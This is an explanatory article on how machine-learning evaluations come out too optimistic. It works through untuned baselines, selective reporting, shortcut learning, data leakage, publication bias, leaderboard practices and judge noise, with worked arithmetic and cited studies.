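# Weak baselines, selective reporting and shortcut learning: how machine-learning evaluations come out too optimistic

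## What does a machine-learning evaluation claim, and how can the claim be too strong?

Machine learning builds programs, called models, that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can check such a program by reading its rules, so researchers set it problems and count how many it gets right. An evaluation consists of that count and whatever the researchers conclude from it. The count can be correct even when the conclusion is too strong, and critics in fields including machine translation, medical imaging and political science have documented how this happens. The three errors that matter most here are comparing a new method with a weak alternative, reporting good results while leaving out bad ones, and crediting a model with the skill under test when it scored well by using some other cue.

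### From data to a score

A hypothetical team wants a model to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It has 10,000 images, each labeled by a radiologist, and half of them show a collapsed lung. The team trains the model on 8,000 images, the training set, and holds back the other 2,000 as a test set. The model then labels the test images, and its score is the share it labels correctly. When other teams adopt the same images, split and scoring rule to make their scores comparable, these three things together form a benchmark.

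A score means little without a comparison. A program that answers "healthy" to every image gets 50% on this test. Such a program, which learns almost nothing, is called a trivial predictor, and its score is the floor of the test. Floors can be surprisingly high. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), cite a benchmark of questions about pictures on which a model that always says "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a..." is right 87% of the time. The more demanding comparison is with a baseline, the method that the new one is supposed to improve on. Suppose the team's baseline is an older image classifier that scores 80%, and the new method scores 85%.

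Before training, the team has to choose hyperparameters. These are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers. A bad learning rate can make a good method perform poorly, so researchers try several values and keep the best. This is called tuning, and the number of values tried, or the computing time spent on them, is the tuning budget. The score also depends on chance, because training typically starts from random numbers and goes through the images in random order. The random seed is the number that determines these random choices. Training the same method on the same data with a different seed produces a slightly different model with a slightly different score.

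Some models learn without labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The hospital team might train a program to choose which waiting patient the radiologist should see next, with a reward for every collapsed lung treated in time. The total reward is the program's score. Chance can affect this score more than it affects the score of a model trained on labelled examples, because the program's early choices determine what experience it learns from later.

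### Three claims from one number

The team's method scored 85% and the baseline 80%. The team can use these scores to claim that its method beats the baseline on this test, that the method will also work in other hospitals with other machines and patients, or that the model has the skill of recognising a collapsed lung. Researchers make all three claims from the same two numbers, often in the same abstract.

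Claims based on a test score need different support depending on how far they generalize. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use the theory of psychological testing to set out what each kind of claim requires. Even generalizing from 2,000 test images to more images of the same kind requires that the test images be independent of the model, randomly drawn from one population, and numerous enough. Extending the claim to other datasets requires evidence that scores hold up when the data, the problem and the scoring rule change. A claim about the skill the test is meant to measure requires an argument, partly conceptual, that the problem captures the skill, the data cover it, and the scoring rule rewards it.

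A claim that one model beats another can hold on new data even when the claim about how often each is right does not. The best-studied case is ImageNet, the photograph-sorting benchmark at the centre of the advances in computer vision after 2012. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers collected new test images by the original method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, concludes that benchmarks are useful to science mainly for their rankings, not the scores themselves.

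The claim about skill has the least support. It depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most defined the skill, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Bean, Kearns and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, as their worked example. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but ask for more care in reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

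A weak baseline undermines only the claim that one method beats another. The new X-ray model still gets 85% of the test images right, even if the method it was compared with was weak. Selective reporting undermines the same comparison when the team reports only its best run, and it undermines the claim about other hospitals when the team tests on data from six hospitals but reports results for only four. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but is not the intended skill. It can undermine the claims that the model works at other hospitals and that it has the intended skill, even when the comparison on this test holds.

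### The bookkeeping of a reported gain

The effect of the first two errors can be calculated. Suppose the team ran the older classifier once, with its default settings, and got 80%. Proper tuning would have raised that to 82%. Suppose the team also trained its own method with ten random seeds, averaged 83%, and reported the best run, 85%.

| | As printed | Under equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 85 (best of ten runs) | 83 (average of ten runs) |
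| Baseline | 80 (untuned) | 82 (tuned as carefully) |
| Gain | 5 | 1 |

In general, write N and B for the average scores of the new method and the baseline under equal tuning, and n and b for the scores in the paper. Then

n − b = (N − B) + (B − b) + (n − N),

or in words: reported gain = true gain + shortfall of the baseline + gain from selection. For the X-ray team that is 5 = 1 + 2 + 2. Four fifths of the advance came from how the team ran the comparison. Counted in mistakes, the paper announces a cut from 20% to 15%, a quarter of all errors gone, when the fair figures are 18% and 17%, or about one error in eighteen.

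The equation is true by definition, but it shows readers what to ask for. The corrections B and N don't appear in the finished paper. Someone has to tune the baseline to find B, and see the runs that the team left out to find N. The "true gain" also depends on the tuning budget, since a method that needs a hundred tries to perform well may lose to its rival when each gets five.

Even the remaining one-point improvement is uncertain. With 2,000 test images, a score near 83% has a standard error of about 0.8 points because of chance in which images are in the test set. The difference between two independent scores of that kind has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Here both methods were tested on the same images, which reduces the uncertainty if they tend to fail on the same ones, but the team would have to calculate by how much. Few teams do such calculations. Of the benchmarks that Bean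 and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

This equation does not account for shortcuts. Liao and colleagues describe a real case that closely resembles the invented one. Researchers had trained classifiers to spot collapsed lungs, but the classifiers failed disproportionately on new, undiagnosed patients. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a model could score well by finding the tube. When the researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance fell by over 20% on the clinically relevant part of the data.

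The models in that case did label that share of the test images correctly, and neither a better-tuned baseline nor an average over fifty seeds would have revealed the problem. The mistake was to assume that models that find images labelled "collapsed lung" can also find collapsed lungs in patients without a tube, who most need a diagnosis. A true gain can be misread in the same way. If the new method scores 1 point higher because it is better at spotting tubes, N − B is still 1, but that doesn't show the method is better at finding collapsed lungs.

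### Internal and external validity

Liao and colleagues based their account on 107 papers that criticise evaluations in particular subfields, including computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and reinforcement learning. They sort the failures using a distinction from evaluation theory. Internal validity concerns whether a method really did better on a single learning problem, meaning one dataset with one scoring rule. External validity concerns how that learning problem relates to others and to the broader task it stands for.

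Poor baselines are an internal failure, and so are differences between implementations that nominally compute the same thing. BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, depends on settings that papers often fail to state, and changing them can move a system's score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, the gap between first and second place was 0.14. External failures come from scoring rules that miss what matters and from dataset quirks such as the chest drains. Selective reporting has no separate heading in the scheme because it can be internal or external, depending on whether researchers selected among runs of one test or among tests.

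One internal danger is that researchers tune their methods against the same public test set for so long that the methods become fitted to its particular examples. This effect has proved smaller than textbooks predict. Studies of ImageNet, several other well-known benchmarks and more than 100 machine-learning competitions found little or none of it. Liao and colleagues add that most of this evidence comes from classification problems, and that tests where methods predict a number instead of a category may be more affected.

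The 107 papers show that the same failures occur in many fields. They don't show how common the failures are, because people write critical papers about evaluations that look suspicious. To see ordinary practice, the reviewers randomly sampled papers from four large conferences from 2016 to 2021 and kept the 103 that evaluated a method on benchmarks. More than 65% of these used three datasets or fewer. So few datasets provide little evidence that a method will work elsewhere, even when every comparison in the paper is fair.

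### Leakage and contamination

A related error is to let the model get information from the test data before it is tested. This is usually called leakage in scientific uses of machine learning and contamination in work on language models. The X-ray team would make this error if many patients had several X-rays and the team split the images at random. Images of the same person would then be in both the training and test sets, and the model could raise its score by recognising a ribcage from the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study of tissue slides with this flaw. Exact copies can also inflate scores. Liao and colleagues report that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a widely used set of small pictures, had duplicates in the training set, and that removing them lowered models' scores by up to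 14% in relative terms.

Leakage in the narrow sense is a fault in the split between training and test data, whereas a shortcut relies on a cue in the input and remains even when the split is perfectly clean. Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, for any false link between inputs and answers that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data. Their eight types therefore include inputs the model should never have received, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. This type of leakage is hard to distinguish from a shortcut such as a chest drain.

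Using this wide definition, the two researchers counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields in 2023. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. Almost a quarter of those, 156, come from a single review of legal research. One review found leakage in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, another in 39 of 50 radiology papers. The total is best read as a lower bound, because most of the reviewers read papers without checking the code, and many fields have had no such review. The two researchers say it is probably a "vast underestimate" in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

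Leakage can also produce a false gain. Political scientists had reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper in their review that made this claim. After they corrected it, the complex models no longer performed substantially better than logistic regression.

The problem is harder to check for in language models, because they train on much of the public internet and outsiders rarely know what their training data included. A weaker model may have "crammed better for the test", as Hardt puts it, in which case even the ranking is suspect. Hardt suggests training every model on the same practice material just before the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a recent case in a benchmark of 500 real bugs from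 public software projects. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the tasks.

The same audit found that the benchmark overstated ability on some problems and understated it on others. Of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve reliably, at least 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions, and many of the tests rejected working solutions. An honest and competent model would therefore probably lose marks on about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

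## How does a weak baseline produce an apparent gain?

The X-ray team weakened its baseline by tuning it too little. Researchers can also leave out a simple method that would have beaten the new one, give the baseline worse settings at test time, compare the two methods at different amounts of compute or levels of accuracy, or copy an old low score from another paper.

### Leaving out the simple method

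Steering a language model means making it include a concept, such as baseball, in whatever it writes. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of neural networks, have tried this by changing a model's internal numbers while it runs. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those numbers down into thousands of features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Turning up the baseball feature should then produce text about baseball, but the obvious alternative is to ask the model to mention baseball.

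*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with sparse autoencoders for steering a language model. It tested them on sets of 500 concepts, tuned each method separately, and had another language model grade the results from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. A paper that compared autoencoders only with other ways of editing a model's internals could have reported a gain, because several of those methods scored even lower.

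The same benchmark tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 and sparse autoencoders scored 0.695. But the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick the autoencoder's feature, its score rose to 0.917, so most of the gap came from the labels. Using the labels to pick features didn't improve steering.

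Such omissions can persist for years because researchers reuse the experimental design of earlier papers, including the choice of baselines. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) describes deep-learning papers that compared their methods only with other deep-learning methods, even though those baselines did no better than simpler methods.

### The arithmetic of unequal tuning

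Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores across the reasonable settings follow a normal distribution with mean 70 and standard deviation 2. A researcher runs the baseline once, at an average setting, so its expected score is 70. The researcher then runs the new method at k different settings and reports the best score.

If F(x) is the probability that one run scores at most x, the probability that all k runs do is F(x) multiplied by itself k times. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, derive the expected best score from this. For normal scores it is

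expected best of k = mean + c × standard deviation,

where c depends only on k.

| Settings tried (k) | c | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.5 |

If the baseline gets one trial and the new method gets fifty, two equally good methods appear 4.5 points apart. Giving the baseline ten trials cuts this false gain to 1.4 points. The first few trials matter most, so even a modest number of baseline trials removes much of the false gain.

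The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that scores are normally distributed, and that the researcher picks the winner on the same test that the paper reports. Random search over settings gives independent trials, but the formula doesn't hold for search methods that use earlier results to choose the next setting. Assuming a normal distribution also overstates the gain from extra trials, because real methods have a ceiling. Bajgar and colleagues measured a reading-comprehension model with randomly chosen settings and found an expected best of 61.3% from one run, 63.3% from five and 63.5% from twenty. If the scores had been normally distributed, the 2-point gain from five runs would have grown to about 3.2 points with twenty, but it grew to only 2.2.

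Careful researchers choose settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score. The formula then becomes mean + ρ × c × standard deviation, where ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. When Bajgar and colleagues changed only the random seed, the rank correlations for two models were 0.10 and 0.18. When they also varied the hyperparameters, the correlation for the reading model was 0.83. If we take these as rough values of ρ, the false gain of 4.5 points shrinks to about half a point at a correlation of 0.10, but only to 3.7 points at 0.83.

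A validation set therefore removes most of the benefit of picking a lucky seed but little of the benefit of tuning. The benefit of tuning should remain, because good settings make a better model, and the tuned model would keep its lead on new data. It is a mistake to credit the method with that lead when fifty trials would have improved the baseline as much.

Which method wins can depend on the tuning budget. Suppose a third method has a higher mean of 71 but a standard deviation of only 1. After one trial each, it leads the first method by a point on average, but after ten it trails by half a point, 72.5 to 73.1. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) propose reporting the expected best score for each number of trials, which one round of random search is enough to estimate. They had found that a smaller model can do better on a small budget and a bigger one on a large budget, as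 *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) recounts.

### Unequal tuning in practice

An optimizer is the rule that training uses to adjust a model's internal numbers in response to its errors. The standard one for language models is AdamW, and a series of papers has claimed that replacements for it train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training of a small model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the earlier papers had claimed for their replacements. Compared with the tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the best was about 1.1 times as fast. The paper that introduced the optimizer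 Soap was one of the few earlier ones to tune its baseline separately, and the speed-up it reported was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Giving both methods identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair. Weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's internal numbers towards zero, works best at about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and 0.6 for the optimizer Lion, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that must be tuned to get a strong AdamW baseline, and warns that imposing AdamW's values on a new optimizer can be just as unfair.

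The same thing happened with LoRA, a way to adapt a language model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Forty-six reported results at a single fixed learning rate, and only one paper tuned the learning rate, batch size and matrix size together. Some of these papers had claimed very large gains, including one of 37.2% on commonsense questions. When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, the best scores were all within 1% to 2% of each other.

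Their explanation is that some variants start training where the error surface curves more sharply, so they need lower learning rates. In one experiment, the best learning rates for LoRA and a variant called PiSSA differed by a factor of ten. If ten equally good methods are compared at any single learning rate, some will look better than others, and those are probably the ones that get written up.

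Weak baselines used over many years can make a whole field appear to progress. One example is metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces two charts of metric-learning methods over time. One shows the scores reported in the papers, which rise steadily. The other shows results from researchers who tuned old and new methods equally, and the early standard method did about as well as its successors.

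### Test-time settings, cost and copied scores

Even a well-trained baseline can lose if researchers run it badly. They might give it a prompt written for another model, a length limit too short for its answer, or a poorly chosen temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Hardware also affects claims about speed. Wen and colleagues disagree with another group's benchmark about which optimizers are fastest, and they attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. They used large batches because their hardware ran efficiently only with those, while the other group used small batches, which favour different optimizers.

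Unequal computation is a particular problem in evaluating systems in which several copies of a language model discuss a question. Five copies talking for two rounds make ten calls to the model, but researchers have often compared them with a single call. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) also compared debate with a majority vote over the five answers the copies gave before any discussion. Across seven benchmarks, one copy of a small Qwen model averaged 72.1%, the best of nine debate set-ups reached 73.8%, and the majority vote averaged 76.9%. The vote takes less computation than the debate, since every debate begins by producing those five answers.

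Other experiments show the same pattern. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, collected results from nine studies, including that of Choi and colleagues. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they had no advantage over a baseline that sampled several answers. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that when both were allowed the same amount of "thinking" text, single agents matched or beat groups of agents on questions that require linking several facts.

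Researchers often can't match the resources of two systems exactly, because systems use text, time, money and outside tools in different proportions. *PACE* proposes a rule that doesn't require an exact match. Researchers choose in advance which resources to compare. If a baseline that uses no more of them does at least as well as the group of agents, communication between the agents has brought no gain. To show a gain, the group has to beat a baseline that used at least as much. Any other result is inconclusive. Speed claims need a similar rule for accuracy, since an equation solver, for example, generally runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer.

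Researchers who copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper avoid having to run the baseline, but they lose control over all these conditions. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Few papers compared their systems with copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40% did by 2019 and 2020. To show the risk, Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese-to-English translations and changed only how the text was prepared for scoring, for instance how punctuation was separated from words. The BLEU score rose from 25.5 to 27.8. A copied score can be too high or too low, but researchers have more reason to check it when it beats their own method.

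### Which of these happen by accident?

In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), Gavin Leech and co-authors list under-tuning the baseline, choosing a weak baseline and running the baseline with worse test-time settings among bad practices that fall short of fraud. Researchers can do any of these unintentionally. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) notes how easily researchers acting in good faith put a baseline at a disadvantage, for example by picking a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method without knowing whether it suits the old one.

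Wen and colleagues found a case in which the baseline was weakened unintentionally. The developers of the optimizer Sophia tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data. Without full shuffling, AdamW worked best at a much lower learning rate than it does on shuffled data. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below half a billion parameters.

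A weak choice of baseline can come from ignorance or from an inherited experimental design. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, adds a third cause, a habit of disregarding work from lesser-known laboratories. Poor test-time settings may just be the defaults. Trying several baselines, seeing the scores and reporting only the baselines they beat is much harder for researchers to do innocently. Trosten left this practice out of his survey of ten papers because a finished paper rarely reveals it. He also rejects the defence that the comparison is fair if everyone does the same, because laboratories differ in how far they go and so the conditions aren't equal.

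For a reader, intent makes little difference. An accidental shortfall of two points inflates the gain exactly as much as a deliberate one.

### Ablations, simple baselines and the best existing method

The meaning of "better than the baseline" depends on the baseline. An ablation removes the new component and keeps everything else. A simple baseline is a well-understood method that needs little compute, and it may not be the best method available.

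| Comparison | In the debate example | What a win supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The same five copies vote without debating | The debate itself helps |
| Simple baseline | One copy answers once | The extra machinery does something useful |
| Best existing method | The strongest known method at the same cost | The new method is an advance |

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, debate beat the simple baseline but not the ablation. A paper that had run only the simple baseline could have correctly reported an improvement but attributed it to the wrong cause. In steering, prompting is both the simplest method and the strongest one that Wu, Arora and colleagues tested, so a paper that omits it doesn't show whether its method beats a simple baseline or a strong one.

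The baselines a paper needs depend on what it claims. For control problems such as routing network traffic, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a series of baselines: a rule of thumb like always taking the shortest path, then classical optimization, then simple learning methods, then the strongest current ones. A paper that presents a new learning algorithm needs a comparison with the strongest current methods. If it claims only that learning is worthwhile for the problem, the earlier baselines in the series matter more. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields, warns that baselines may be weak if they were selected by a different procedure from the new model. When methods perform equally well, *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) recommends the simpler one.

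### When the new idea has had less tuning

Researchers sometimes object that these demands are unfair to new ideas. People have had years to learn how to get good results from AdamW but only a few months with a new optimizer, so a field that rejects every method that loses its first comparison may discard good ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give this objection some support in *Steering LLMs?*, which retested the sparse autoencoders that had performed badly in *AxBench*. They used the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts to identify which concept each feature represented, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. The autoencoders then came close to the average score of 0.615 that *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, though they still fell short of prompting.

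Some of that recovery probably comes from an easier test. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best-matching feature-label pairs, so they tested the method on concepts for which it had a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, possibly because they were simpler. Still, the original score had clearly understated what autoencoders can do.

Even if the objection excuses a loss, it doesn't justify claiming a win over an untuned baseline. Researchers whose method loses under equal tuning can still claim that the idea works, that it comes within a stated distance of the best method, or that it has some other advantage. For example, Lion and another optimizer, Adam-mini, need less memory than AdamW and were at most 5% slower in tests by Wen and colleagues. Researchers can also argue that their method has room to improve. The natural evidence is a plot of expected best score against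 number of trials in which the method's curve is still rising when the budget runs out and the baseline's has flattened.

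## How does selective reporting inflate results?

Even with a carefully tuned baseline, a comparison can be unfair if researchers choose which results to report after seeing the scores. They can choose among runs of one method, tasks they tested it on, scoring measures, or versions of a model. Authors, reviewers and editors then choose which papers are published.

### Runs, tasks and measures

The X-ray team selected among runs when it reported the best of ten seeds, and the formula for the expected best of several trials gives the size of that gain. Selecting among tasks inflates results in much the same way. Suppose the new classifier is no better than the baseline, and chance moves the measured difference at each of six hospitals by a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team reports only the four hospitals with the best results, the average gain will be about 1 point. The differences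 between hospitals may also be real, for instance because the method suits certain scanners. The reported gain is then true of those four hospitals, but readers who take them as typical will wrongly expect it elsewhere. *Position* (Oh, 2026) cites research on time-series forecasting in which choosing the right datasets could make the vast majority of methods look superior.

Outcome switching means planning to judge a method by one measure and then reporting another because it gave a better result. The X-ray team would do this if it planned to report accuracy but switched to the share of collapsed lungs found. Switching can change which method looks best. In forecasting, for example, average squared error penalises large misses much more heavily than average error does, so the two can favour different methods. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of a false win on each measure. With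 five independent measures, its chance of at least one false win is 23%. Measures of the same predictions tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure would lie between 5% and 23%. In medicine, researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance, which lets outsiders catch a switch, but machine-learning papers rarely have such a record.

### Choices made in good faith

Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices a study leaves open, such as which images to exclude, when to stop training and how to count an ambiguous answer. Each option may be defensible, but bias arises when the results influence the choice. This can happen even if the researchers never compare two options and pick the better one.

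Suppose the X-ray team's method does worse than the baseline on its first run. Someone checks the code, finds that it loaded the images at the wrong resolution, fixes this and runs it again. The team reports the second result, whatever it is. If the first result had been good, nobody would have checked the code. Suppose also that the true gain is zero, the resolution makes no difference, and the standard error is 1 point. Half the time the first result is positive, and those results average 0.8 points. Otherwise the team reports a second run, which averages zero. The team's average reported gain is therefore 0.4 points, although it discarded only runs that it had good reason to distrust.

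### The publication filter

Selection among whole papers can distort a field even if every paper describes its experiment accurately. Suppose many teams test methods whose true gain is 0.5 points, each with a standard error of 1, and journals publish only gains above 2. Write g for the true gain, s for the standard error and t for the threshold. With normally distributed errors,

average published gain = g + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (t − g) / s.

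Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a. In this example a is 1.5, so the fraction is 0.1295 / 0.0668, or 1.94. The average published gain is 2.44, nearly five times the true gain.

| True gain | Share of studies published | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.37 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.44 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.53 |
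| 2 | 50% | 2.80 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 |

Published results for a method that does nothing and one that adds half a point look almost the same. Selective reporting inflates large true gains only slightly, and more precise experiments also reduce the inflation. If teams use about sixteen times as much data to cut the standard error from 1 point to 0.25, and journals still publish only gains of at least two standard errors, then half the studies of the 0.5-point method get published, and their average gain is 0.70 points.

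In machine learning the threshold for publication is often lower, because few papers test for significance and a score above the baseline's may be enough. With a threshold of zero and a standard error of 1 point, journals would publish 69% of the studies of a method with a true gain of 0.5 points, and the average published gain would be 1.01 points. Each published result would be less inflated than under a higher threshold, but half of all studies of methods with no true gain would also be published. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, are meant to prevent results from affecting what is published.

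### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. The odds that one model beats another are 10 to the power of (score gap / 400), so a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

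In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised some companies for testing many versions under code names and publishing only the best. To count these versions, they collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including a separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. The true numbers may be higher, since the researchers couldn't identify the makers of another 14 models. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

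In the researchers' simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average version. The paper's list of findings gives about 100 points from 10 versions, which doesn't match the simulation it describes. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employed many of them. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

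In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators said that any company could test as many versions as their system had room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. They estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes come in. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. It also argues that choosing a version that really is better isn't a bias, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

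After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that picking the best of 50 identical versions gains 17.7 points, but their formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact multiplier for the best of 50 is 2.25, which gives 14 points, close to the operators' figure of 11. If the versions' true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same multiplier gives a gain of about 47 points. Only about 4 of those points come from noise, and the other 43 come from answers that voters prefer.

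LMArena is therefore right that most of a large gain would not be statistical error. The ranking can still mislead, because a company that picks the best of 27 versions competes with companies that entered one, which is unequal tuning again. Voters' preferences also reflect only one kind of quality, and Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel. This removes the noise but leaves the unequal number of attempts. The researchers propose publishing every score and capping the number of versions tested at once, which deals with both problems.

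### How easily the choice of tasks changes the winner

At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of abstracts mention the "state of the art", meaning the best result so far. Such claims usually rest on an average over many tasks. Oh compared every pair of top models on each of ten public leaderboards, using 20 models on most of them. A pair failed if the model with the better average won on 60% of the tasks or fewer, if its average lead was at most a fifth of the lead's standard deviation across tasks, or if dropping 20% of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order. The share of pairs that failed ranged from 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on a forecasting leaderboard scored by squared error. Scoring the same forecasting models on the same data by absolute error lowered the share to 62%.

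The check on dropped tasks matters most here because it measures how much researchers can influence which model wins by choosing the tasks. Depending on the leaderboard, leaving out a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order of 32% to 75% of the pairs. Larger benchmarks don't necessarily solve this. When Oh sampled fewer MMLU subjects, the failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

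These percentages don't measure how many claims are false, because many of the pairs are nearly tied, and nearly tied models will fail such checks even when everyone reports everything. The combined rate is also high partly because failing one of the three checks is enough to count. When a model wins on average but loses on most tasks, the claim that it has the best average is true, and it is too strong only if readers take it to mean that the model is better in general. Still, on MMLU the failure rate was highest among the top ten models, which are the ones most likely to be the subject of such claims.

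### Gains the size of the measurement error

Many benchmarks of open-ended writing use a language model as the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 such judgments to find out how small a difference these benchmarks can detect. Nine judge models scored answers from 42 systems three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set of questions chosen because systems differed on them. With one judge and the usual number of questions, two systems had to differ by between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the set, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Anand also converted 60 improvements from published papers to the same scale and found a median of 0.28 points.

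Adding questions helps less than one might expect. For q questions and j judges, each scoring once, the error variance of a system's score is roughly

A/q + B/j + C/(q × j),

and the smallest detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). A measures how much the systems' relative scores change from question to question, B how much they change from judge to judge, and C the remaining variation. More questions shrink the terms with q but leave B/j untouched, so a single judge's preference for certain systems stays in the result however long the test is.

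The closest comparison is on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that accounts for 17 of the 60 improvements. The median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below the smallest detectable difference of 0.54. A threshold of 0.54 implies a standard error of about 0.28 for the difference between two systems. If none of the 17 methods worked and researchers published every positive difference, the median published gain would be about 0.19, close to the 0.17 that Anand found.

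The methods may still have value despite the match. Papers often compare two closely related systems, which a judge probably treats alike, so those comparisons may be less noisy than comparisons among Anand's more varied systems. Anand also used generic scoring instructions, and using MT-Bench's own instructions lowered the detectable difference at about 30 questions from 0.61 to 0.56, still more than three times the median gain. The comparison is less exact for the other 43 improvements, because most came from one-off tests whose noise nobody has measured.

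Judges agreed far more closely when asked which of two answers was better than when asked for a score. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and the median gain in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points. Researchers who can choose the order could produce a typical gain from that alone. In Anand's audit of papers that use such judges, about 16% controlled the order and about 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation. When a paper doesn't state this, a reader can't tell whether the printed score was the only one or the best of several.

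### Agents that reuse one benchmark

Automated research agents routinely select for high scores. These agents are language models that work through a task in many steps. One may propose a change to a program, test it on a benchmark, keep it if the score rises, and repeat this hundreds of times. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the winning candidate's score in such a search overstates its performance on new data, and does so more as the number of candidates grows.

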